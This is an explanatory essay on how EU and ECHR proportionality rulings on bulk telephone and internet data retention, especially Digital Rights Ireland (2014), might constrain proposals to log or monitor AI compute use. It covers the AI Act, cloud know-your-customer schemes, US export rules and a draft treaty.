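# European proportionality rulings on bulk data retention as limits on compute monitoring

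## Compute monitoring and the European proportionality test

Compute monitoring means tracking who uses powerful computer chips, for how long, and for what kind of work. Some proposals to restrict or ban the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on it. Building one of these systems takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, so a government that knows who has access to large numbers of chips also knows who could be building one. Private firms own most of those chips. To learn how they are used, a state would have to order the firms to keep records and, in some designs, to hand the records over.

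No known European ruling decides whether a state may order *blanket logging* or *threshold monitoring* of computing. Blanket logging would require firms to keep records on all users, however little computing they use. Threshold monitoring would cover only groups of chips or training runs above a stated size, which firms would report or the state would inspect. The nearest precedents concern telephone and internet companies, which several governments have ordered to store records of their customers' calls and messages. European judges have reviewed such orders for more than a decade, using a fixed set of steps to test whether each order is proportionate. In the best-known case, in 2014, the EU's highest court struck down an EU-wide storage law. Any conclusion about compute monitoring is therefore an argument by analogy, and chip records differ from phone records in ways that may matter to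 a judge.

### Compute, chips and cloud rental

Compute is the processing work that computer chips do, here mainly to train or run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm almost for free, but chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power. Regulators have taken an interest in compute because a state can find chips, count them and deny people access to them.

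Training is the phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, and it uses more compute than any other part of development. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. The EU's AI Act already uses this unit, applying extra duties to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Chips differ in speed, so the research group Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is one Nvidia H100 chip. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

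Many AI developers rent chips from cloud firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google because a large data centre costs a great deal up front. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the compute capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic. An order to a handful of cloud firms would therefore cover much of the most advanced work. It would miss companies that run their own chips for their own purposes, as Meta does, unless it also applied to chip owners.

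### What a compute log could contain

A compute log is a record of who used which chips, when, for how long and, in some designs, for what kind of work. Cloud firms already routinely collect most of this information to bill customers, detect fraud and keep their services running, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a survey of large and small firms' privacy policies and interviews with several firms.

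| Information | Examples | Do cloud firms hold it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and payment | Name, billing address, card details, internet (IP) addresses, times of access | Yes |
| Hardware rented | Chip type, number of chips, chip-hours, network layout | Yes |
| Behaviour of the cluster (the linked machines) | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Behaviour of single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some firms do |
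| Type of workload | Training a model, running a finished one, non-AI work | Firms can estimate it from the rows above |
| Code and data | The customer's program, training data and settings | Usually not |

A cloud firm can estimate how large a training run could have been from the hardware row alone. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, the ceiling is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million, or roughly 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips rarely run at full speed, and at 40 per cent of it the total is about 10²⁵, the figure in the AI Act. The firm can work this out without seeing the customer's program. But if the customer splits the work among several firms, none of them can estimate the total from its own records.

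Identifying the type of workload takes more guesswork. Heim and colleagues report that software trained on technical measurements has identified AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but caution that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when each error could mean a false report to a regulator. Results have since improved slightly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy from a chip's power draw alone.

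Cloud firms design their systems so that they typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data, and a compute log of the kind described here would not change that. The closest comparison is a phone bill, which lists numbers, times and durations but not what anyone said. However, Heim and colleagues concede that some technical measurements could expose details of the customer's data. A log can also be revealing without any content. It mostly describes a business when the customer is a company with 10,000 chips, but for a student who rents one chip from a bedroom, the same fields give the student's name, rough location and working hours.

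### Two courts and their texts

Two European courts could hear a challenge to a logging order. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation that includes non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom.

The Court of Justice applies the Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose current version the European Union (2016) published in its Official Journal. Four of its rights bear on a compute log:

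- Article 7 covers private and family life, home and communications.
- Article 8 covers personal data. Whoever handles such data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law. An independent authority must supervise compliance.
- Article 11 covers freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive and impart information without interference by public authority.
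- Article 16 covers the freedom to conduct a business, which matters because the firms would bear the work of logging.

None of these four rights is absolute. Article 52(1) sets the conditions under which a legislature may limit them, and the proportionality test comes from that paragraph. Under Article 51(1), the Charter binds EU countries only when they are implementing EU law. A purely national logging law might in theory fall outside the Charter, but EU data protection rules cover so much private record-keeping about people that a link to EU law would probably be easy to find.

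The Strasbourg court applies the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), which has no such restriction. Article 8(1) gives everyone the right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. Article 8(2) permits interference only if it is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of these aims: national security, public safety, the country's economic wellbeing, preventing disorder or crime, protecting health or morals, or protecting other people's rights and freedoms. The preamble gives states a "margin of appreciation", or some room for their own judgment, which the court supervises.

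Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, Article 52(3) of the Charter gives it the same meaning and scope but allows the EU to provide more protection. The case law of the European Court of Human Rights therefore serves as a minimum standard for the Court of Justice of the EU.

Court of Justice judgments also have to be distinguished from the opinions that usually precede them. In most cases an Advocate General, an officer of the court who must be impartial and independent, studies the dispute and proposes an answer in open court. According to Eurofound, an EU agency, the opinion follows some weeks after the hearing and the judgment several months after that. If a case raises no new question of law, the court may decide it without an opinion. According to a European Parliament briefing, the post originated with the French delegation at the Treaty of Rome talks, which fiercely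 opposed letting judges publish dissents. An opinion can supply good arguments and hint at how the court may rule, but the judges are free to reject it, and only the judgment decides the law.

### The steps of the test

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019) set a required order for the questions under Article 52(1). If a measure fails an early question, it fails the whole test and the later questions need not be considered.

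The proportionality test applies only when there is an **interference**, a measure that limits a protected right and therefore needs justification. Suppose a state orders a phone company to keep a list of every number its customers dial. Storing the list interferes with the customers' privacy, even if no official ever opens it. If the police open it, they interfere a second time. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2025), in *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*, treat storage and access as separate interferences for this reason. By analogy, a state could not defend a compute log simply by promising that few people would read it.

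The interference needs **a basis in clear law**. People must be able to find the rule and foresee, in general terms, when it applies. In *Benedik v. Slovenia*, the police had used a temporarily assigned IP address to obtain an internet subscriber's identity. The Strasbourg court found the law on this unclear and its safeguards too weak, so it did not consider whether the police had a good reason.

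The next step is to check whether the measure breaches **the essence of the right**, its core content, which no public benefit can outweigh. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. In its 2014 ruling on data retention, it found no such breach for records without content. A compute log that leaves out code and data looks more like those records.

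The measure must also serve **a recognised aim**. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police wanted to identify the owners of SIM cards activated in a stolen phone. The Court of Justice accepted the fight against ordinary crime as a sufficient aim, because names and addresses reveal little about a person's life. A deeper intrusion would have needed a weightier aim. The EDPS advises lawmakers to describe the aim in enough detail to test the measure against it. "Making AI safe" would probably be too vague, but a court could test a measure against an aim such as "detecting unlicensed training runs above a stated size".

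A measure meets the **suitability** requirement if it can help achieve its aim. If a town wants to reduce burglaries at night but switches its street cameras on only by day, the measure is unsuitable even though the aim is good.

Even a useful measure can fail on **strict necessity**, the requirement that a limit on privacy go no further than its aim demands. A law that made bars photocopy every customer's identity card to keep out teenagers would fail, because looking at the card would work as well. Much of the argument over compute is likely to be about whether milder options would be enough. Threshold monitoring is milder than blanket logging, so a state that wanted to log everybody would have to explain what threshold monitoring would miss. It would also have to assess how well existing rules work, including the AI Act's duties on developers, because the EDPS considers a proportionality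 assessment incomplete without this. A government could respond with Ansari's point that the Act relies on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

The last step, **balance**, is to judge whether the gain justifies the harm to people's rights. France kept the fingerprints of people suspected but not convicted of offences. Such a database may well help to solve crimes, but in *M.K. v. France* the Strasbourg court held that it failed to strike a fair balance between public and private interests. Technical evidence can inform a judgment like this but cannot settle it. In a 2016 opinion on the bulk storage of communications records, an Advocate General wrote that the balancing step opens a debate about "what kind of society we wish to live in".

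Judges do not always separate these steps. The Court of Justice often uses "proportionality" to mean suitability and necessity together, and in several privacy cases it ended its analysis after finding that a measure went beyond what was strictly necessary. The Strasbourg court considers suitability, necessity and balance under the phrase "necessary in a democratic society", and Article 8 of the Convention does not separately mention essence.

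### Confidential communications and the exception for states

Most of the Luxembourg rulings on stored phone and internet records also involve the European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), or ePrivacy Directive. Article 5(1) requires EU countries to keep communications and the related traffic data confidential. Traffic data are the data a network processes to carry a communication or bill for it, such as the numbers, times and durations of calls. Location data show where the user's device is. Anyone other than the users needs their consent to intercept or store communications and traffic data, except for the technical storage needed to carry a message. Article 6 requires the provider to erase traffic data or make them anonymous once it no longer needs them for transmission. It may keep what it needs for billing, but only until the period for disputing the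 bill or pursuing payment ends.

Article 15(1) lets a country pass a law restricting these rights when that is a "necessary, appropriate and proportionate measure within a democratic society" for national security, defence, public security, or action against crime or unauthorised use of the communications system. The article expressly mentions laws that make providers retain data "for a limited period". Erasure is therefore the default, and a government that wants data retained has to justify the exception.

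The European Commission proposed amendments to the directive in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications and the digital Omnibus* (2025) shows them marked up against the existing text. The wording described here comes from the version consolidated in 2009.

The directive probably would not cover a compute log. Under Article 3 it applies to publicly available communications services on public networks, whereas a customer who rents chips is paying for computation, and carrying messages is incidental. If a court agreed, cloud firms would have no duty under Article 6 to erase their usage records, and a state could order them to keep those records without relying on Article 15(1). That would remove a fairly important obstacle for the state, but the Charter and the Convention would still apply. Neither confines privacy or personal data to telecommunications,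 and the Court of Justice has applied the Charter to other kinds of record, including those that airlines keep on their passengers.

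## Proposed schemes for monitoring AI computation

A court that applied the Charter or the Convention to compute monitoring would need to know whom the law covered, what firms had to record, who could read the records, and for how long. Existing laws and proposals differ widely on these points. At one extreme, the EU's AI Act requires a developer to submit a notice about a single AI model. At the other, a state could order firms to log every user's computing, though none of the papers discussed here recommends it. Customer checks by cloud firms fall between the two, as does a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI.

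### Notification under the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider, the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. A company that has booked 20,000 H100 chips for three months would usually know before training began that it would exceed the threshold.

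The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. It describes a company and its product and need not identify the model's users. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under the Act's preamble includes later stages such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, so a developer cannot stay below it by splitting the work into phases. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the amount of compute and the training time, and provide it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

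Commission staff who handle this information have a duty of confidentiality. The public sees only a list of the models that the Commission classes as posing systemic risk. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Article 53, which covers developers generally, sets no retention period.

The Act also leaves the threshold itself open, since the Commission may change it through secondary legislation as chips and algorithms improve. Cloud firms have no matching duty to report large training runs. The Commission therefore has no routine second set of figures to compare with the developer's, which is the weakness that Ansari identified. (The wording described here is that of the Act as adopted in 2024, before the amendments of 2026.)

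### Customer checks by cloud firms

In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud firms verify their customers' identities, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Cloud firms would keep records on customers whose use passed a compute threshold and report high-risk ones to the US government. Egan and Heim wanted the government to adjust the threshold over time so that it covered only developers of the most advanced models.

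In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues developed the idea, arguing that cloud firms could also verify what large customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. They presented the scheme as a way to protect customers' code and data, because it relies mainly on records the firms already hold. But they called balancing privacy against risk reduction a critical challenge that would grow as cloud firms took on more of a regulator's work.

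Their case study was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It told the US Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud firms to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The department's draft, published in January 2024, would have required cloud firms to record each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

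The United States has since returned to the subject through export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced US chips could therefore rent them in another country. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule intended to close this gap, citing national security. Its press release does not mention customers' privacy.

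Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking who the data centre's customers are. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after it has received the chips. A data centre in Frankfurt using Nvidia chips could therefore need a US licence because of the customers it serves.

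Compute becomes "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores about 15,800, which makes the threshold equal to roughly 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system. Morrison Foerster expects the industry to question both the figure and the method of adding sites together. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

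The providers mostly have to check ownership. The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A data centre would have to look into the ownership of many customers who turn out to have no link to those countries. It would also have to add up how much compute the covered companies use in total. The threshold limits which data centres need a licence, but does much less to limit which customers' ownership they examine.

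*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The rule also introduces licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the US can avoid the licence requirement if BIS receives monthly reports. US export rules generally require firms to keep transaction records for five years.

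An earlier BIS policy on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and Macau gives the government a more direct view of cloud users. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, if the chips are for rent, an applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba. The applicant must also describe how the buyer will screen its customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that the buyer also may not pass on the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) of a model trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

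Identity checks of this kind had met legal objections before the 2026 rule. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how AI systems gain abilities after training, reports that critics had found know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for cloud firms incompatible with other regulation, including privacy rules. It cites a 2024 submission from a US think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, but does not examine the conflict.

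### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI proposal goes much further, because it aims to stop some training altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues believe that building it with anything like current methods could cause human extinction, and they want to postpone it, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and suggest a staged version that would start with transparency measures.

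The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach each threshold in 30 days, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed, as in the earlier cloud-rental example.

| Training run | Consequence | H100s needed for 30 days |
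|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring under the draft treaty | About 10 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban under the draft treaty | About 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the Commission under the AI Act | About 10,000 |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the AI Act requires a notice. Several existing models already exceed that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

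A second limit, on hardware, would bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals but many university departments and small companies. However, at the speed assumed in the table, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and only 18 days to reach 10²². A small firm could therefore use unmonitored chips for a run that legally required approval.

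Inspectors in the monitored facilities would determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. They would have continuing physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could do some of the work. For approved training runs, inspectors would also check that the developer used only permitted methods, such as those on an agreed list. This requires much more than a compute log, because to recognise a new training method, an inspector needs to see something of how the developer trains its models, which is often a company's most valuable secret.

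Before any of this could work, the coalition would have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues consider it insufficient to track only new ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of chips that nobody is watching. They also reject voluntary registration, since China would assume that the United States was hiding chips and vice versa. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would instead combine several methods:

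- Owners would have to report the chips they hold, and investigators would follow sales through the supply chain.
- Agencies would look for unusual electricity use and study public information.
- Inspectors could visit suspected sites, and whistleblowers could report hidden ones.

Electricity records are better suited to finding large sites than small ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them need about 700 kilowatts before cooling, which should stand out in a power company's records. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly the same as a home charger for an electric car. A search of electricity data for clusters that small would include many innocent households and businesses, whereas mandatory reporting would at least start with people who own the chips.

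The coalition's authorities would approve and monitor training. The treaty would also support separate verification by the United States and China, since each would want to confirm that the other was complying. Information about a European company's training runs could then reach two foreign governments. The paper's main description of the plan does not say how long such information would be kept. The paper describes its numerical limits as best guesses and leaves much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would have to complete.

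Scher and colleagues list the possible leaking of sensitive information through verification among their plan's drawbacks, and accept that a government could abuse centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They mainly respond that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarianism, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. They add that international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse.

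That answer may persuade a reader who shares the paper's view of the danger, but it compares the treaty only with doing nothing. The strict necessity step of the European test also requires considering milder measures. The paper discusses some of these, such as voluntary registration and tracking only new chips, and argues that they would fail. It gives much less detail on how the proposed safeguards would work.

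### Blanket logging as a limit case

None of these schemes is blanket logging. The AI Act and the MIRI draft both exempt small training runs, and Egan and Heim designed their threshold to leave out ordinary customers. The US rule can lead a data centre to check many customers, but it does not require the centre to log everything they do. Blanket logging is therefore a hypothetical design, included here because it most closely resembles the phone-record laws.

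Scher and colleagues, who propose the strictest scheme, argue against extending it to consumer computers. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers at all, and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". However, they explain how a state could come under pressure to try. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate they cite. To keep catching models of the same ability, a government would have to lower its limit at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three.

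The proposed treaty would restrict research into better algorithms so that its compute limit would not have to be lowered. By the proposal's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would verify compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The treaty would thus rely partly on closer monitoring of a small group of people to avoid monitoring everyone's computers. If the restrictions failed, or if a government rejected them as an attack on scientific freedom, there would again be a case for lowering the compute limit.

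The way people use finished models also creates pressure to monitor more users. Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI point out that a model can perform better if it has more computation when it answers a question. For example, a small model, Qwen3-4B, matched larger reasoning models using such a technique. A threshold for training compute would not capture any of this gain. To detect it, a government would have to look at how customers run models, and far more people run models than train them.

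The paper considers two ways to detect misuse beyond identity checks. A cloud firm could look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden jump in the computation a customer uses to search for software flaws. The paper leaves open whether misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use. Alternatively, an automated system could examine the content of some customers' work and keep a log only if it found strong signs of a particular misuse, such as the development of a pathogen. For customers who rent chips and run their own models, this might need advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it.

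Even with those advances, they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be lawful or make commercial sense. The obstacles they mention include legal and contractual privacy duties, cost, and the need for cloud firms to coordinate. They think the methods look more promising together. An alert about content and a jump in computation might jointly justify inspecting selected logs, unless a verified customer had a legitimate explanation. But they say that nobody has yet studied the legal, technical and commercial feasibility in depth, and they do not test the idea against any particular law. They would like cloud monitoring to be possible, and their doubts are best read as leaving the question open. Their employer, Google, sells cloud services and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

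The content scan and blanket logging would intrude in different ways. A scan that keeps only flagged material would hold records on few people, but a machine would have to read what the others were doing. Blanket logging would leave the content alone and keep a record of everyone. For comparison with the phone-record cases, it makes sense to assume a fairly moderate version:

- Every cloud firm would record each customer's identity, the type and number of chips, and the start and end of each session. Companies that run their own chips would do the same for their internal users.
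- The firms would store the records for one year and give them to the authorities on request.

A harsher version would extend the duty to home computers, or send all the records straight to a government database.

A government's best argument for the moderate version would be that developers can split their work. Someone who wanted to avoid a threshold could open hundreds of accounts with different firms, each too small to report, and only records on small customers would reveal the connection. Such a run would be difficult because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly and links between distant sites are slow, though it may become easier as methods improve. But nearly everyone in the log would be incapable of the conduct the government was looking for. At the speed assumed above, a person renting a single H100 would need about 790 years to reach the AI Act's threshold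 and 79 years to reach the MIRI ban's threshold.

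## Digital Rights Ireland (2014): blanket retention struck down

The Data Retention Directive, a 2006 EU law, is the closest Europe has come to blanket logging. It made phone and internet companies store records of every customer's communications for at least six months, in case the police later wanted them. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) declared the Directive invalid, and its later rulings on stored phone and internet records build on that judgment.

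### The 2006 Directive

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 allowed EU countries to order data retention but did not oblige them to. As Granger and Irion (2014), in *The Court of Justice and the Data Retention Directive*, recount, 15 member states had no retention law in 2004. After the terrorist attacks in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, governments wanted a common rule, and the 2006 Directive turned the option into a duty. Each country had to pass a national law that made providers keep the following:

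- For phone calls, both numbers, the subscribers' names and addresses, and the times at which the call began and ended. Providers also had to keep records of unanswered calls if they already stored them.
- For mobile calls, the identifying numbers of the handsets and SIM cards, and the cell (the area served by a mast) in which the call started.
- For internet access, the subscriber's name and address, the IP address, and the times of logging in and out.
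- For email and internet calls, the user's identity, the intended recipient, and the times of logging in to the service and out of it.

The Directive covered companies as well as individuals. It barred providers from keeping the content of communications under its rules, and it did not apply to information that people looked up online. Each country chose a retention period between six months and two years. Someone who made ten mobile calls a day would have had about 1,800 calls on file under the shortest period and 7,300 under the longest.

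### The cases from Ireland and Austria

Ireland had voted against the Directive and soon challenged it, arguing that the EU's powers over the single market were the wrong legal basis for it. The CJEU rejected this argument in 2009 because the Directive regulated only what companies did. The court did not consider fundamental rights. Meanwhile, constitutional courts in Germany, Romania and the Czech Republic struck down their countries' versions of the law. Sweden was so slow to adopt its own version that the CJEU ordered it to pay €3 million, according to *Privacy Is More Than Just a Seven-Letter Word* (Ojanen, 2014).

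The successful challenge began in August 2006, when the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland sued in the Irish High Court. The group claimed only that it owned a mobile phone and had used it since June, not that the police had looked at its records. In Austria, the government of the province of Carinthia, Michael Seitlinger, Christof Tschohl and 11,128 other applicants also brought challenges. The Irish and Austrian courts asked the CJEU whether the Directive was valid. The Austrian court observed that almost everyone affected by retention had done nothing to justify it.

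### Storage and access as separate interferences

The CJEU held in paragraph 34 that the duty to retain the data was in itself an interference with the right to private life, and in paragraph 35 that access by the authorities was a further interference. It did not matter whether the information was sensitive or whether anyone had suffered inconvenience. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), who work for groups that campaign against mass retention, write in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention plans* that the CJEU has always treated storage and access as separate interferences.

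The seriousness of the interference depended on what the records could reveal. The Court stated in paragraph 27 that the data, taken as a whole, may allow "very precise conclusions" about people's private lives, including their daily habits, where they live, their movements, what they do and whom they know. A year of calls could show things that a single call would not, such as where a person sleeps, when they leave for work and which friends they have stopped calling. Granger and Irion cite a case in which a newspaper turned six months of a German member of parliament's retained phone data into a visual record of his life.

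The CJEU considered the interference wide-ranging and particularly serious. It added that people who do not know when their data are being used are likely to feel under constant surveillance. Whether the data allow precise conclusions about people's private lives has since become the usual test for a serious interference. According to the Council of the EU's *Future rules on data retention in the European Union* (2025), the CJEU has treated interferences as not serious where the data allow no such conclusions, for example where they only identify a subscriber.

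The judges found in paragraph 39 that the Directive left the essence of the right to private life intact, because it did not let anyone learn the content of communications. They found the same for the right to data protection, because the Directive contained some security rules.

Both commentaries criticise the distinction between content and other data. Granger and Irion point out that knowing someone made a single call to a domestic violence helpline can reveal as much as a recording of the call. Ojanen argues that collection moves closer to the core of the right as it becomes more systematic, and that the most massive forms may already reach it. These are good objections to treating call records as harmless, but the CJEU did not do that. It reviewed the Directive strictly under the remaining steps.

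### A valid aim and a useful measure

The Directive's official purpose was to harmonise national rules in the single market. In paragraph 41, the CJEU instead considered what it called the material objective, which was to make data available for investigating and prosecuting serious crime. It readily accepted that aim. Granger and Irion find this approach hard to reconcile with the 2009 ruling, which had upheld the Directive as a market measure.

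The CJEU also found the measure suitable, because the data gave investigators additional opportunities to solve serious crimes (paragraph 49). Seitlinger, Tschohl and the Portuguese government had objected that criminals could use anonymous services or methods of communication that the Directive did not cover. The Court agreed that this limited what retention could achieve but held that it did not make the measure unsuitable (paragraph 50). By analogy, a compute log would not be unsuitable merely because some chips were hidden from it.

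The judges cited no statistics in reaching this conclusion, and few existed. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that robust quantitative evidence for the effectiveness of retention remains "limited, if not absent altogether". In a 2020 study for the European Commission, law enforcement bodies could not say precisely how many cases such data had decided. An academic study published in 2026, covering 11 EU countries from 2000 to 2019, found that crime fell after a retention law came in, but only after a year or more. The fall appeared to result from people feeling watched rather than from arrests and prosecutions, even though the law's stated purpose was to help investigators.

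### Why a vital aim does not prove necessity

In paragraph 51, the Court accepts that fighting serious crime is "of the utmost importance" and that success may depend heavily on modern investigation techniques. But it holds that this aim, "however fundamental it may be", does not in itself make a retention measure necessary.

An important aim does not by itself make a measure necessary. Suppose the police are looking for an arsonist in a city of a million people. Catching the arsonist matters just as much whether they search one street or every home, so to justify searching every home, they would have to explain why the smaller search would fail. Without this requirement, a government could justify almost any surveillance by naming a grave enough threat. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, notes that the CJEU repeated the point about terrorism in 2016.

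The CJEU also had to decide how strictly to review the legislature's judgment. It held that this depends on factors such as the right at stake, the seriousness of the interference and its aim (para. 47). Because the interference here was so serious, the Court held that the EU legislature had less discretion and that review should be strict (para. 48).

### The defects

In paragraphs 56 to 59, the Court found that the Directive applied to all subscribers and all the main means of electronic communication, and so interfered with the rights of "practically the entire European population". It covered people with no link to serious crime, "even an indirect or remote one". It made no exception for professional secrecy, so records of lawyers' calls to their clients were retained too. It also did not limit retention to a particular period, area or group of people likely to be involved in serious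 crime, or to others whose data could help to prevent or prosecute it.

**Access.** The Directive left each country to define serious crime and did not restrict use of the data to precisely defined offences. It set no criterion for limiting the number of officials who could see the data. Above all, according to paragraph 62, no court or independent body had to review a reasoned request before the authorities obtained the data. Ojanen cites a 2011 Commission evaluation, which found that only eleven countries required a judge's approval for each request. In some countries, the authorities with access included the military, border agencies or tax offices.

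**Retention period.** In paragraphs 63 and 64, the CJEU objected that the Directive did not tie the retention period to need. Providers had to keep every category of data for at least six months, whether or not it was likely to be useful for that long, and countries had no objective criteria for choosing a period between six months and two years. The CJEU did not set a maximum. According to Granger and Irion, its Advocate General, Pedro Cruz Villalón, had gone further and considered periods measured in years unnecessary except in exceptional circumstances.

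In paragraphs 66 to 68, the CJEU criticised the Directive's protection of the stored data. The Directive allowed providers to consider cost when deciding how well to secure the data, although a leak could have exposed the movements and contacts of millions of people. It required member states to have the data destroyed at the end of the retention period but, in the CJEU's view, did not ensure that the destruction was irreversible. Providers could also store the data outside the EU, where the independent supervision required by Article 8 of the Charter was not fully guaranteed. The security rules were therefore too weak to satisfy strict necessity, even though they had been enough to preserve the essence of data protection.

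### Was blanket coverage fatal on its own?

The CJEU concluded in paragraph 69 that the EU legislature had exceeded the limits of proportionality. The Advocate General had suggested limiting the period to which such a ruling would apply, but the judges did not, so the Directive was legally invalid from the day it took effect in 2006. The EU has not replaced it, though the Commission is assessing whether to propose a new law.

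Striking down the Directive did not automatically void national retention laws. Granger and Irion argue that these laws still had to comply with the ePrivacy Directive and the Charter, including the standards in the new judgment. A government that wanted to keep its law therefore needed to know whether it could continue storing everyone's data under tighter access and security rules or had to store data on fewer people.

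The judgment is unclear on this point. According to the press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), the directive was invalid because it did not limit a serious interference to what was strictly necessary. That reason is compatible with either view.

Granger and Irion read the ruling as a ban on indiscriminate retention for law enforcement. They call it an "instruction to discriminate" that undermines the whole basis of retention schemes. In PILA's *Litigation success for Irish NGO* (2014), TJ McIntyre of Digital Rights Ireland is similarly quoted as saying the court had found "untargeted monitoring of the entire population" unacceptable in a democratic society.

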